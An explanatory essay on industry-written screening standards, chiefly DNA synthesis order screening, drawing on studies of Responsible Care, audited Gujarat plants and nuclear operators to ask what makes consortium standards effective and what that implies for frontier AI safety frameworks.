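# Industry-written screening standards: who finds the gaps, and what this means for frontier AI safety frameworks

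## What is a consortium screening standard, and where can it leave gaps?

A consortium standard is a set of safety or screening rules that a group of companies, usually competitors, writes for its own members. Members agree to check orders, payments or uploaded files for signs of misuse and to refuse any that fail the check, often years before any law requires them to. Companies in the same market that have not agreed to follow the rules are non-members.

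Many developers of the most capable AI systems have recently begun publishing something similar, a frontier AI safety framework, which sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, treat such policies as a form of self-regulation and argue that governments should not rely on them, because a developer's incentives only partly match the public interest. The frameworks are a few years old, but DNA suppliers, card networks and online platforms have run their own schemes for much longer, and people have found harmful cases that got through.

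### What the companies screen

DNA suppliers make genetic material to order. A laboratory sends a sequence, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it, within a day for some short pieces. To screen an order, the supplier checks who the customer is and uses software to compare the sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", which could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin. *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), from a research body called the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), recommends that suppliers take contact details and an affiliation for every order, look more closely at anyone ordering a sequence of concern, and decline the order if they cannot verify that the customer is legitimate. Suppliers also have their own industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which five of them founded in 2009.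 If its members' screening fails badly, the people harmed are members of the public who have no connection to the supplier.

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard write security rules for the banks that issue cards and the shops that accept them, including rules on how shops protect card numbers. Banks and networks also check individual transactions for signs that a thief is using the card. Transfers between bank accounts have separate rules, aimed partly at scams in which a criminal persuades someone to send money. A failure costs the account holder first, and then whichever bank or shop the rules make responsible.

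Online platforms share lists of hashes, which are short codes that software computes from files. A hash lets a platform recognise a file or a close copy without anyone sharing the file itself. The best-known lists cover images and videos of child sexual abuse that analysts have already reviewed. A platform computes the hash of each upload and checks it against the lists. When it misses a match, the person shown is harmed again, usually without knowing it.

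### Detection, compliance and coverage

Suppose the shops in a town agree to ask young customers for proof of age before selling them alcohol, and each puts a sticker in the window to announce it.

In one shop, the cashier asks for a card, studies it, and sells beer to a fifteen-year-old boy with a very good fake. This is a detection gap, a harmful case that a company fails to catch even though it follows the rules. The fake card is an evasion, a deliberate attempt to get something harmful through a screen, but a detection gap can exist before anyone tries to exploit it. The till records the sale like any other, so the shop has no reason to check it again. Finding the gap takes someone who already knows the right answer, such as the boy's mother or a tester who submits cases known to be bad.

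Another shop has the sticker, but on Friday nights the queue is long and nobody asks. This is a compliance gap, a member's failure to do what the rules require. Here the evidence exists inside the shop. Staff know about it, and an auditor or inspector with the right to see the security footage might too.

A third shop never joined the scheme, and it sells beer to teenagers. Those sales fall in the coverage gap, which is the harmful activity that passes through companies the rules do not bind. The sales don't appear in any member's records, and an auditor paid by the scheme has no reason to visit the shop. The people likely to notice are those who look at the whole town, perhaps a police officer or a local reporter, or a member annoyed at losing trade.

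The remedies differ too. Training cashiers to spot better fakes does nothing about a shop where nobody asks.

Screening can also fail by stopping someone legitimate. A shop may refuse to sell wine to a thirty-year-old who left her ID at home, a supplier may delay a vaccine researcher's order to query it, a bank may block a traveller's card, or a platform may remove a lawful file because somebody put its hash on the list by mistake. EBRC notes that many sequences unique to the organisms on the US government's control lists are benign, so a screen that looks only for those organisms will flag harmless orders and still miss some hazards that aren't on the lists. Companies hear about wrongly blocked customers at once, through complaints and lost sales, but may never hear about a harmful order that they filled. This gives them a reason to loosen their screening. A catch rate also means little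 without the false alarm rate, because a supplier that refused every order would catch every harmful one.

### Who pays for screening

A company that screens spends money and time and loses some customers, while most of the benefit goes to others. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders because they do not bear the cost of that harm. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) illustrate this with a Volkswagen recall over a brake fault that could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who bought the cars. Competition makes the problem worse because each company can gain an edge by being less careful than the rest, even though all of them might prefer a market in which everyone is careful. Askell and colleagues ask why drug makers, who also profit from speed, do not compete by cutting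 back on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make the companies bear much of the cost of failure.

A free rider is a company that benefits from the trust or safety others work to create without doing its share. It can be a member of the programme or an outsider, and the difference matters a good deal. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of voluntary environmental programmes, describes such a programme as a club whose members earn a shared good reputation by doing more than the law requires. A free rider inside the club uses the reputation but skips the work, which the review calls shirking. The club can counter this with outside audits, disclosure of what members do, and sanctions. Potoski and Prakash add that some shirkers are small firms without the staff or knowledge to comply, and for those a fine is probably the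 wrong remedy. The evidence on whether such programmes change behaviour at all is mixed.

None of those tools applies to a company that never joined. Such a company can sell more cheaply or ask fewer questions, and it still benefits if the public trusts the industry. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* warns that free riding can lead member firms to leave such a scheme and eventually cause its collapse.

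Customers and governments can put pressure on a non-member in ways the consortium cannot. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes how US screening of DNA orders moved from voluntary practice towards government action, partly because the industry supported binding requirements. That support makes sense if members are tired of competing with companies that do not screen. The move is incomplete. A US policy of 5 November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy from approved suppliers, with the rules introduced in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report. The title of *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), suggests that the policy does not cover privately funded buyers. NTI, a security nonprofit,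 wants Congress to include them.

### Why 80% of the market is not 80% safe

An invented example shows how much the coverage gap can matter. Consortium members hold 80% of a market and catch 95% of the harmful requests they receive. Non-members do not screen. A requester makes one attempt, choosing each company with probability proportional to its market share.

Out of 100 such requests, 80 reach members, who catch 76 and miss 4. The other 20 reach non-members, who catch none. The overall catch rate is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. Of the 24 requests that get through, 20 do so because the standard doesn't cover non-members, and only 4 because members' screening missed them.

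The catch rate is zero for requesters who know which company does not screen, however good the members' software is. If half of all harmful requesters know and the rest choose at random, the overall catch rate is 38%.

| Situation | Catch rate, company picked at random | Catch rate, requester knows who does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Members hold 80% and catch 95% | 76% | 0% |
| Better screening: members catch 99% | 79.2% | 0% |
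| Wider membership: members hold 90% | 85.5% | 0% |
| One member with 10% of the market quietly stops screening | 66.5% | 0% |
| Stricter rules: members catch 99%, but some leave and the share falls to 60% | 59.4% | 0% |
| Every company joins and screens, catching 95% | 95% | 95% |

Market share mostly describes where ordinary customers shop. As a measure of safety, it is at best an upper limit, which members would reach only if their screening were perfect and people with bad intentions chose suppliers the way other customers do. If one member quietly stopped screening, the consortium's advertised share would still be 80%. The row with stricter rules gives example numbers for a trade-off that Potoski and Prakash describe, in which demanding standards cost more to meet, so fewer firms may join. The example is too pessimistic in one respect, since some real non-members screen voluntarily.

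The 80% is close to a real claim in IGSC's launch announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, which put the five founders' share of the world's gene synthesis capacity at about 80%. Seventeen years later, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, set a goal that by 2030 more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop DNA-making machines should screen both orders and customers. A share of capacity is different from a share of companies, because a few large firms can hold most of the capacity while most firms stay outside the consortium. Monrad and colleagues also want 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, easy access for legitimate customers, and enough uncertainty that a bad actor cannot easily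 tell which suppliers might let an order through. The last condition aims to keep the world in the middle column of the table, and it also limits what an investigator can responsibly publish about a named company.

### How a gap comes to light

The weakest evidence that a member follows the rules is self-attestation, the company's own statement that it does, with no outside check. The US government's 2024 framework for DNA suppliers relied on it. Federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that had signed such a statement, renewed it each year, and promised to tell customers within three days if they stopped complying. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), blamed self-attestation for dangerous gaps in adherence. A supplier could lie, but it could also sign in good faith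 and be wrong, because EBRC's workshops with the industry found that suppliers had no way to measure how well their screening performed.

In a third-party audit, someone outside the company checks its compliance, though the company may still choose and pay that person. A red-team test is an authorised attempt to find weaknesses in a safeguard so that the company can fix them. Audits of records are good at finding compliance gaps, and red-team tests are good at finding detection gaps. Both normally need the company's consent, so neither does much about coverage gaps. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) reports that a supplier had to demonstrate its screening to join the IGSC but that the consortium did not require a retest, so membership was evidence of a supplier's screening only at the time it joined.

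The company itself is best placed to find gaps, since it can test its own screen and repair it quietly. EBRC heard that some DNA suppliers had hired private teams to do this, and *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes an IGSC working group's attempt to build a common test of accuracy. A paid auditor sees only what the contract allows. Academic researchers can compare many companies at once, and they have a reason to publish. Journalists can test a company's screen without being invited. In 2006, three years before the IGSC existed, a *Guardian* reporter obtained a segment of smallpox DNA by post. Regulators can demand records, but only from companies under their legal authority. Finally, victims may learn of a gap when it harms them. Victims of card fraud often find out from a bank statement. Someone whose abuse images are circulating may never find out,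 and with DNA the first sign could be an outbreak.

The useful questions about a gap in any of these schemes are who found it, how long it had existed, and what changed afterwards. If reporters and victims keep finding gaps first, the scheme's own checks are not working well. The age of a gap is harder to establish, because public records usually show when it was discovered but not when it began. Once a gap is found, a consortium might rewrite its rules, expel a member, or do nothing until a legislature steps in. The known cases are a skewed sample. A company that finds and fixes its own gap often has no duty to tell anyone, whereas researchers and journalists publish, so the public record probably gives outsiders more of the credit than they deserve.

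## Does joining a voluntary standard make companies safer?

Known gaps are a skewed sample, so a fair test of a consortium standard needs records on every company in a market, including those where nobody has found a gap. No such public records exist for DNA screening, but they do for pollution from American chemical plants. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected yearly reports of toxic emissions from all but the smallest plants, and economists have used them to compare plants whose owners joined the industry's voluntary programme with plants whose owners did not.

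### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body (now the American Chemistry Council), launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Every member had to adopt the programme, whose six codes contained over 100 management practices. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

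The codes required certain activities but let each company decide what results to aim for. A member had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much. King and Lenox (2000) note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a plan to save office paper might have met the requirement. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to remove persistent offenders, but it had never removed anyone.

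Voluntary standards can go wrong in two ways. A company with a bad record may join to deflect criticism (adverse selection), or a company may relax after joining because campaigners and regulators pay it less attention (a form of moral hazard). Both problems depend on outsiders being unable to tell which members are working to meet the standard. Membership may also help a company accused of negligence argue in court that it followed accepted practice.

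King and Lenox looked for both problems in the records of 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but these were big firms that owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its specific line of business, and counted a plant as dirty for its kind if it emitted more than predicted. This is a fairer measure than total emissions because some products are much dirtier to make than others.

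Members tended to be larger than non-members and better known among business students, who were asked which companies they recognised. Members were also dirtier, which fits adverse selection. They worked in dirtier lines of business and polluted more than other companies in the same line.

King and Lenox give good reason to doubt that joining sped up improvement, but much weaker evidence that it slowed improvement down. Members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors, but the difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. That method estimates the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it may miss a real effect. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

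Comparing members with non-members may understate Responsible Care's benefit. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it. But Lenox gave most of the credit for the industry's progress to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

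### Pollution rose, but accidents fell

Such comparisons can mislead because companies choose whether to join. If companies that struggle to cut pollution are more likely to join, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for this using records from 1988 to 2001 for 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms.

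The researchers looked for something that pushes a company to join but has no direct effect on the plant under study. Suppose local politics in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical more likely to join. Membership would cover all of Dow's plants, including one in Louisiana that New Jersey politics doesn't directly affect. If pollution at the Louisiana plant then changes, membership is a likely cause. This logic fails if Dow develops cleaner equipment for New Jersey and installs it in Louisiana too, so the researchers had to assume that such spillovers were small.

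They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to about four years of that decline.

That number should be treated with some caution, because an earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, reached a milder result with a smaller sample of 2,735 plants. Members' plants emitted about 20% more per employee than comparable plants before the correction for which companies joined, but only 3% to 5% more after it, a difference that could have been chance. In the draft's main estimate, the plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The two versions differ on whether membership made plants dirtier, but both suggest it did little, if anything, to make them cleaner.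 The size of the correction also suggests that most of the original difference came from which companies joined rather than from what they did afterwards.

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. Their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* defines these as accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. A second method, which paired members with similar non-members, found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate uses pressure from pollution regulators as the push to join, so it will be too high if that pressure also led companies to repair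 or replace dangerous equipment. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

A likely reason why a programme would prevent accidents but do nothing about pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. The company therefore has its own reasons to take good advice about explosions. Most screening failures are more like emissions, because they harm outsiders.

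All these results describe Responsible Care before it required outside checks of every member. By 2002 the association had replaced the original codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that the association made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005.

### Does the threat of expulsion change who joins?

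If poor performers join a scheme because it won't expel them, a scheme that does expel members should attract better companies. Lenox and Jennifer Nash, a specialist in environmental codes, tested this on four trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, reports that dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who broke the rules.

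Lenox and Nash offer expulsion as a speculative explanation, and four programmes are probably too few to support a firmer one. The causation could also run the other way, since an association whose members are mostly clean already may find it easier to agree on expelling the rest.

The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and deliver chemicals, backed its code with a believable threat of suspension or expulsion. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, the association started its own code in 1991 and the next year suspended several companies for missing the deadline for their first self-assessments. All of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies for refusing to take part. After members voted in 1998 for compulsory on-site audits by an outside firm, it expelled nine more that refused to be audited, but would not publish their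 names. The chemical manufacturers, by contrast, said they had expelled nobody, although some companies reportedly resigned under pressure to improve.

Distributors had a commercial reason to accept all this. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the distributors that handled their products, and one shared audit was less trouble than a separate inspection by every supplier. Nash also describes interviews at 16 mid-sized chemical companies in 1995. Some of the companies said that Responsible Care had barely changed what they did, but all 16 had begun to check the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short. Companies seem to find it easier to enforce standards on their business partners than on themselves.

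An expelled company usually stays in business outside the standard, so a compliance gap becomes a coverage gap. The association can do little about that, because antitrust law stops its members from organising a boycott or raising prices for a competitor. Customers and suppliers can still decide on their own to deal only with members, and if enough do, expulsion costs the company significant money.

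### The auditors of Gujarat

An association can only expel companies that it knows are breaking the rules. Often it learns this from the company itself, or from an auditor the company has chosen and paid, just as shops choose and pay the assessors who check their card security. The best evidence on how such payments affect the accuracy of audits comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The trial tested a legal requirement, not a voluntary standard, but the auditors' conflict of interest is the same.

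From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its licence for a false report, but plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change the system for two years at about half, chosen at random, of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat.

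| | Usual system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Rechecks | A sample at the end of year two, without the auditors' knowledge | A random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In year two, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

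A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost around 40,000 rupees. The usual fee was lower, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Staff from engineering colleges rechecked reports by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. These colleges never audited the plants in the trial, so none of the plants were clients they needed to please.

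Under the usual system, in 29% of audits the auditor reported a reading within the legal limit when the recheck found it was over. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, presumably because very low ones would have attracted more suspicion. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, which brings the rate to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, and they reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

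The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the other group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. These had the most to lose, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, which included cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. A consortium that copied the audits but had no penalties might get honest reports about plants that were as dirty as before.

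Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the trial cannot show how much each change mattered. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency even when someone rechecks the work, and without rechecks a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned. A separate, non-randomized analysis suggested that the reward for accuracy helped in the second year.

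Better auditors did not reduce the share of plants that submitted no audit at all, which was around 30% under each system. Some of these plants disputed that the rule applied to them, and others preferred to risk a penalty.

### The nuclear operators

The strongest case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect and rate each plant, and the ratings affect what the plant pays for insurance. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute closely and, according to King and Lenox, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

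Economists checked Responsible Care by comparing members with outsiders, but nobody can check this the same way. As Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out, almost all the companies in a concentrated industry tend to join such a programme at about the same time, so there are no outsiders to compare them with. A comparison of the two schemes can still show which parts of the nuclear scheme Responsible Care lacked.

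Neither fear for the industry's reputation nor peer pressure is enough to explain the difference. Chemical companies feared for their industry's reputation after Bhopal, and their association held thousands of meetings a year at which strong performers could press weak ones to improve. But for most of the 1990s the association relied on what members reported about themselves, whereas INPO sent inspectors to the plants.

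The institute could also turn to a regulator. Twice it passed its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. The commission could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Presumably the institute had tried persuasion first. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and the possibility that it would step in may have been enough to make other companies listen to the institute's inspectors.

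The role of insurance is harder to judge. Insurance can make a company careless, because someone else will pay for the damage, or more careful, if the insurer inspects the company and charges more for bad practice. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance is most likely to make companies more careful overall when the risk is a catastrophic accident that harms people other than customers, since ordinary market pressure does little to prevent those. A reactor accident fits that description. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and the argument is mainly theoretical. Insurance plausibly contributed to the nuclear record, but the paper doesn't show how much.

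The most convincing explanation is that the institute learned from inspections which plants were dangerous, and the regulator gave it a way to make them change. But the institute also had few companies to watch, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a company was less likely to lose business by spending on safety. DNA suppliers and AI developers don't have that protection from competition.

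### Tests for any scheme

The evidence supports six questions that anyone can ask of a consortium standard. They run roughly from the best supported to the least.

1. **Who chooses and pays the people who check members, and does anyone recheck their work?** This is the only question with a randomised trial behind it. An audit that the member buys for itself should carry little weight until someone independent has repeated a sample of the measurements.
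2. **Can someone outside the scheme punish a bad result?** Gujarat's plants and America's reactors both faced a regulator with real powers. King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, adds that pressure from campaign groups can sometimes serve the same purpose.
3. **Has the scheme ever expelled a member?** A written policy of expulsion did not keep polluters out of Responsible Care. The evidence that real expulsions work better comes from only four programmes.
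4. **Do buyers or suppliers refuse to deal with companies outside it?** That pressure got chemical distributors to accept audits. Nash knew of no study showing whether the audits made them safer.
5. **Do the rules require a result?** A DNA standard could set the share of known dangerous test orders that a supplier must catch. Even the outside reviews that Responsible Care offered in the 1990s checked only that a company had, say, a plan for transport accidents, and did not test whether the plan worked.
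6. **Could a stranger compare members with non-members?** King and Lenox warn that in many industries a study like theirs would be almost impossible. They could do it because the law required emissions reports from both groups.

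## Who found the weaknesses in DNA order screening?

Before any outsider had tested DNA suppliers, some were already checking their orders. Blue Heron Biotech, an American company, was one of the first. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to test Blackwatch, a program from a Seattle firm called Craic Computing. Blackwatch compared each order with the genomes of pathogens and toxins on a US government control list, and a person looked into any match. But suppliers had no standard way to verify customers' identities, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

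Suppliers also worried that they might help commit a serious crime by filling an order they hadn't understood. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to make the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in the smallpox vaccine.

### The Guardian's order

In June 2006, a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to buy a tiny part of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London. The article reported that many DNA suppliers did not screen their orders, or did not always do so. Scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and at Craic Computing had advised the reporter on how to keep the DNA as harmless as possible, so the people who wrote the screening software helped the newspaper expose the gap.

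The reporter's purchase showed that a stranger could order this short piece of DNA without anyone asking why. Some biosecurity specialists replied that buying such a piece is only the first step in a long and difficult process, and that there are other ways to get hold of a pathogen. They were right that the parcel could not have started an epidemic. The purchase still led to calls for regulation, and Epstein and colleagues think suppliers probably took it as a warning of how badly a real misuse would damage the industry.

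That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis. They wanted to make misuse less likely and to lobby for sensible rules before Congress passed another law like the one on smallpox. They worked out with the FBI how a supplier should report a suspicious order. But the consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

### The standards contest of 2009

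Five German suppliers had meanwhile formed a group called the International Association Synthetic Biology. Its draft code of conduct required software to compare each order with GenBank, a public database of known DNA sequences, and a human expert to decide what the closest match was. If the match was worrying, the supplier had to investigate the customer before making the DNA. Many suppliers already worked this way, but it was expensive because the cost of an expert's time was not falling as quickly as the price of DNA.

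In July 2009 the association announced that it would publish the final code that November. Shortly afterwards two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper method in which software would compare orders with a prepared list of dangerous sequences, without involving an expert. This was faster but less thorough, and critics said it was weaker than what many companies were already doing. The journal *Nature* called the contest a "standards war". By September the two companies had withdrawn their proposal.

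On 19 November the two companies that had tried to drop human review joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the IGSC. Its protocol was very similar to the German code and required an expert to review any order that might contain part of a pathogen or toxin.

The companies settled on the more expensive standard even though they competed on price. One likely reason is that the US government had been working on its own guidance since 2007 and published a draft eight days after the IGSC's launch. If the industry had adopted a visibly weaker standard just before that, it would have invited stricter rules. The contest also took place in public, among a few companies that knew each other's methods well enough to criticise them. Outsiders can compare two written standards much more easily than they can see how carefully a supplier's staff follow one.

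### What members promise to do

The IGSC calls its rules the Harmonized Screening Protocol. The protocol has had the same five parts since 2009.

1. **Sequence screening.** The member compares every order with the consortium's own database of regulated pathogens and with at least one large public database. An expert reviews any match and accepts the order, accepts it subject to further checks on the customer, or rejects it.
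2. **Customer screening.** Every customer gives an institution, a shipping address and contact details, and the member checks the name against government lists. Anyone ordering a regulated sequence must also explain what it is for, and the member verifies the customer independently.
3. **Record keeping.** Members keep the results of their screening for eight years.
4. **Refusal and reporting.** Members turn down orders that fail the checks and report suspicious ones.
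5. **Regulatory compliance.** Members follow the laws on exports and on dangerous pathogens.

At the launch, there was no shared database of pathogens, and each company used its own. By the second version of the protocol, in 2017, the IGSC had built a shared database and promised to update it every year. Members also agreed to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories, such as those of governments, universities and companies doing legitimate research.

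Version 3.0 (September 2024) gives more advice on judging customers. Staff should know enough biology to follow the customer's explanation, and should consider whether the customer seems knowledgeable and consistent. Members may not sell DNA from regulated pathogens to a reseller that won't say who the final users are. Members must still keep records for eight years, although the US government asked for only three in its framework of the same year.

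The protocol's second part is probably its weakest, because it relies on judgement. Software can detect that an order matches a dangerous virus, but a member of staff then has to decide whether the customer has a legitimate use for it, such as vaccine research, usually from documents and emails the customer supplied.

### How the consortium checks its members

Some doubts about the industry's checks came from inside it. In *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, Diggans and Leproust (2019), of the supplier Twist Bioscience, wrote that the industry's growth and new methods made current practice worth revisiting.

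The IGSC's entry test was due for revision. In 2022 the consortium tested applicants' software on a small set of controlled sequences and a set of 1,000 sequences, most of them not controlled, presumably to see whether the software raised too many false alarms. According to *Workshop Report* (Beal, Carter and colleagues, 2022), neither set was meant to be comprehensive and both were "significantly out of date". One of the report's four authors worked for Integrated DNA Technologies, a founder of the IGSC.

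The IGSC doesn't require members to retest, so a supplier could change its software, lose its experts or take on twice as many orders and still be a member in good standing. The IGSC had 23 members in 2022, according to EBRC, and has since grown to 34.

It is unclear whether the consortium has introduced a retest since then. Epstein and colleagues mention none in their account of version 3.0. In December 2025, Beal and Alexanian wrote in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* that there was still no agreed way to verify that a supplier screens effectively. Pilot projects now let suppliers test their software on a government set of sequences to see whether it meets a basic standard, but audits that also cover customer checks are still to come.

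Testing members regularly is hard, partly because experts disagree about the right answers. When an IGSC working group compared the results of several screening tools, it agreed on whether to class a sequence as harmless or potentially dangerous for 76.4% of the sequences. It disagreed about 5.1%, and scientists had studied the rest too little for anyone to be sure. Beal and Alexanian propose marking the disputed sequences and leaving them out of any test that has consequences. A supplier could then fail only on sequences about which nearly everyone agrees.

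People at the 2022 workshop worried that a shared test might label as dangerous something a supplier had already shipped after a reasonable decision, exposing the supplier to legal claims. They also worried that developers would tune their software to the test, and that no one would do more than a minimum standard required. These are fair objections to a badly designed test, but they don't justify stopping after the first test. A tester can change the questions each year and keep them secret.

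Outside pressure for such tests has grown. EBRC's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025) recommended that, from January 2026, federally funded researchers should buy only from suppliers that had passed an outside assessment of their basic sequence screening. But *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (2024) had already pointed out that no certifying authority existed, and that a proper certificate would have to cover customer checks, decisions and records as well as software.

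### Thirty-six of 38 suppliers

The J. Craig Venter Institute, a research organisation, reported in 2015 that suppliers widely followed the government's voluntary guidance. Eight years later, three MIT researchers, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, tested the screening by placing orders. With the FBI's approval, they ordered DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people, from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researchers concluded that nearly all the screening practices in use in October 2023 had failed to reject disguised orders for dangerous material.

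Epstein and colleagues write that twelve "of these companies" belonged to the IGSC, which could mean twelve of the 38 they tested or twelve of the 36 that shipped. Only two suppliers did not ship, so on either reading at least ten consortium members did, which is at least 83% of the members tested.

Because almost every supplier shipped, the study can reveal a problem across the industry but offers little evidence that members were more careful than non-members. Even if both of the suppliers that didn't ship were members, which is the most favourable case for the consortium, picking two suppliers at random would give the same result roughly one time in ten.

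### The consortium's reply

The IGSC responded in the *Bulletin* in June 2024, a month after the researchers released their results. It called the study misleading and argued that the suppliers knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at MIT, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly.

This objection is serious because customer checks exist so that legitimate scientists can buy dangerous sequences, which they need for vaccines and diagnostic tests. If a supplier's software flagged the order and an employee confirmed that the buyer was a leading university laboratory, the supplier should ship it under the protocol. The study would still count that supplier as a failure, along with one that never looked at the order. And since the buyers really were MIT scientists, their success doesn't prove that a criminal without such connections would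 have received the same parcel.

Esvelt described the buyer differently in his Senate testimony the following month, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (2024). He said the buyer gave a false name, had no connection with influenza research, and pretended to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. Esvelt doesn't mention the consortium's reply, but his account is directly relevant to it, because a careful supplier might have wondered why such an organisation wanted DNA from a pandemic virus.

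Both accounts could be accurate, because an order can have a visible connection with MIT and still come from someone lying about their name and employer. It then matters a great deal whether the supplier contacted anyone at MIT or just relied on the famous name. If members did everything the protocol asks and still shipped to this buyer, the protocol had a detection gap. If they skipped the follow-up, they had a compliance gap, and stricter written rules would not have helped.

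The suppliers' records could show which it was, because they should include whether the software flagged the order, whom the staff contacted and what they learned. Members must keep screening results for eight years, so those from October 2023 should exist until 2031. An auditor could examine them without publishing anything useful to a criminal or naming a company.

The IGSC's reply also defended only its own members, and at least 24 of the suppliers that shipped were not members. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The consortium represents companies under criticism, and Esvelt founded SecureDNA, which offers suppliers free screening software.

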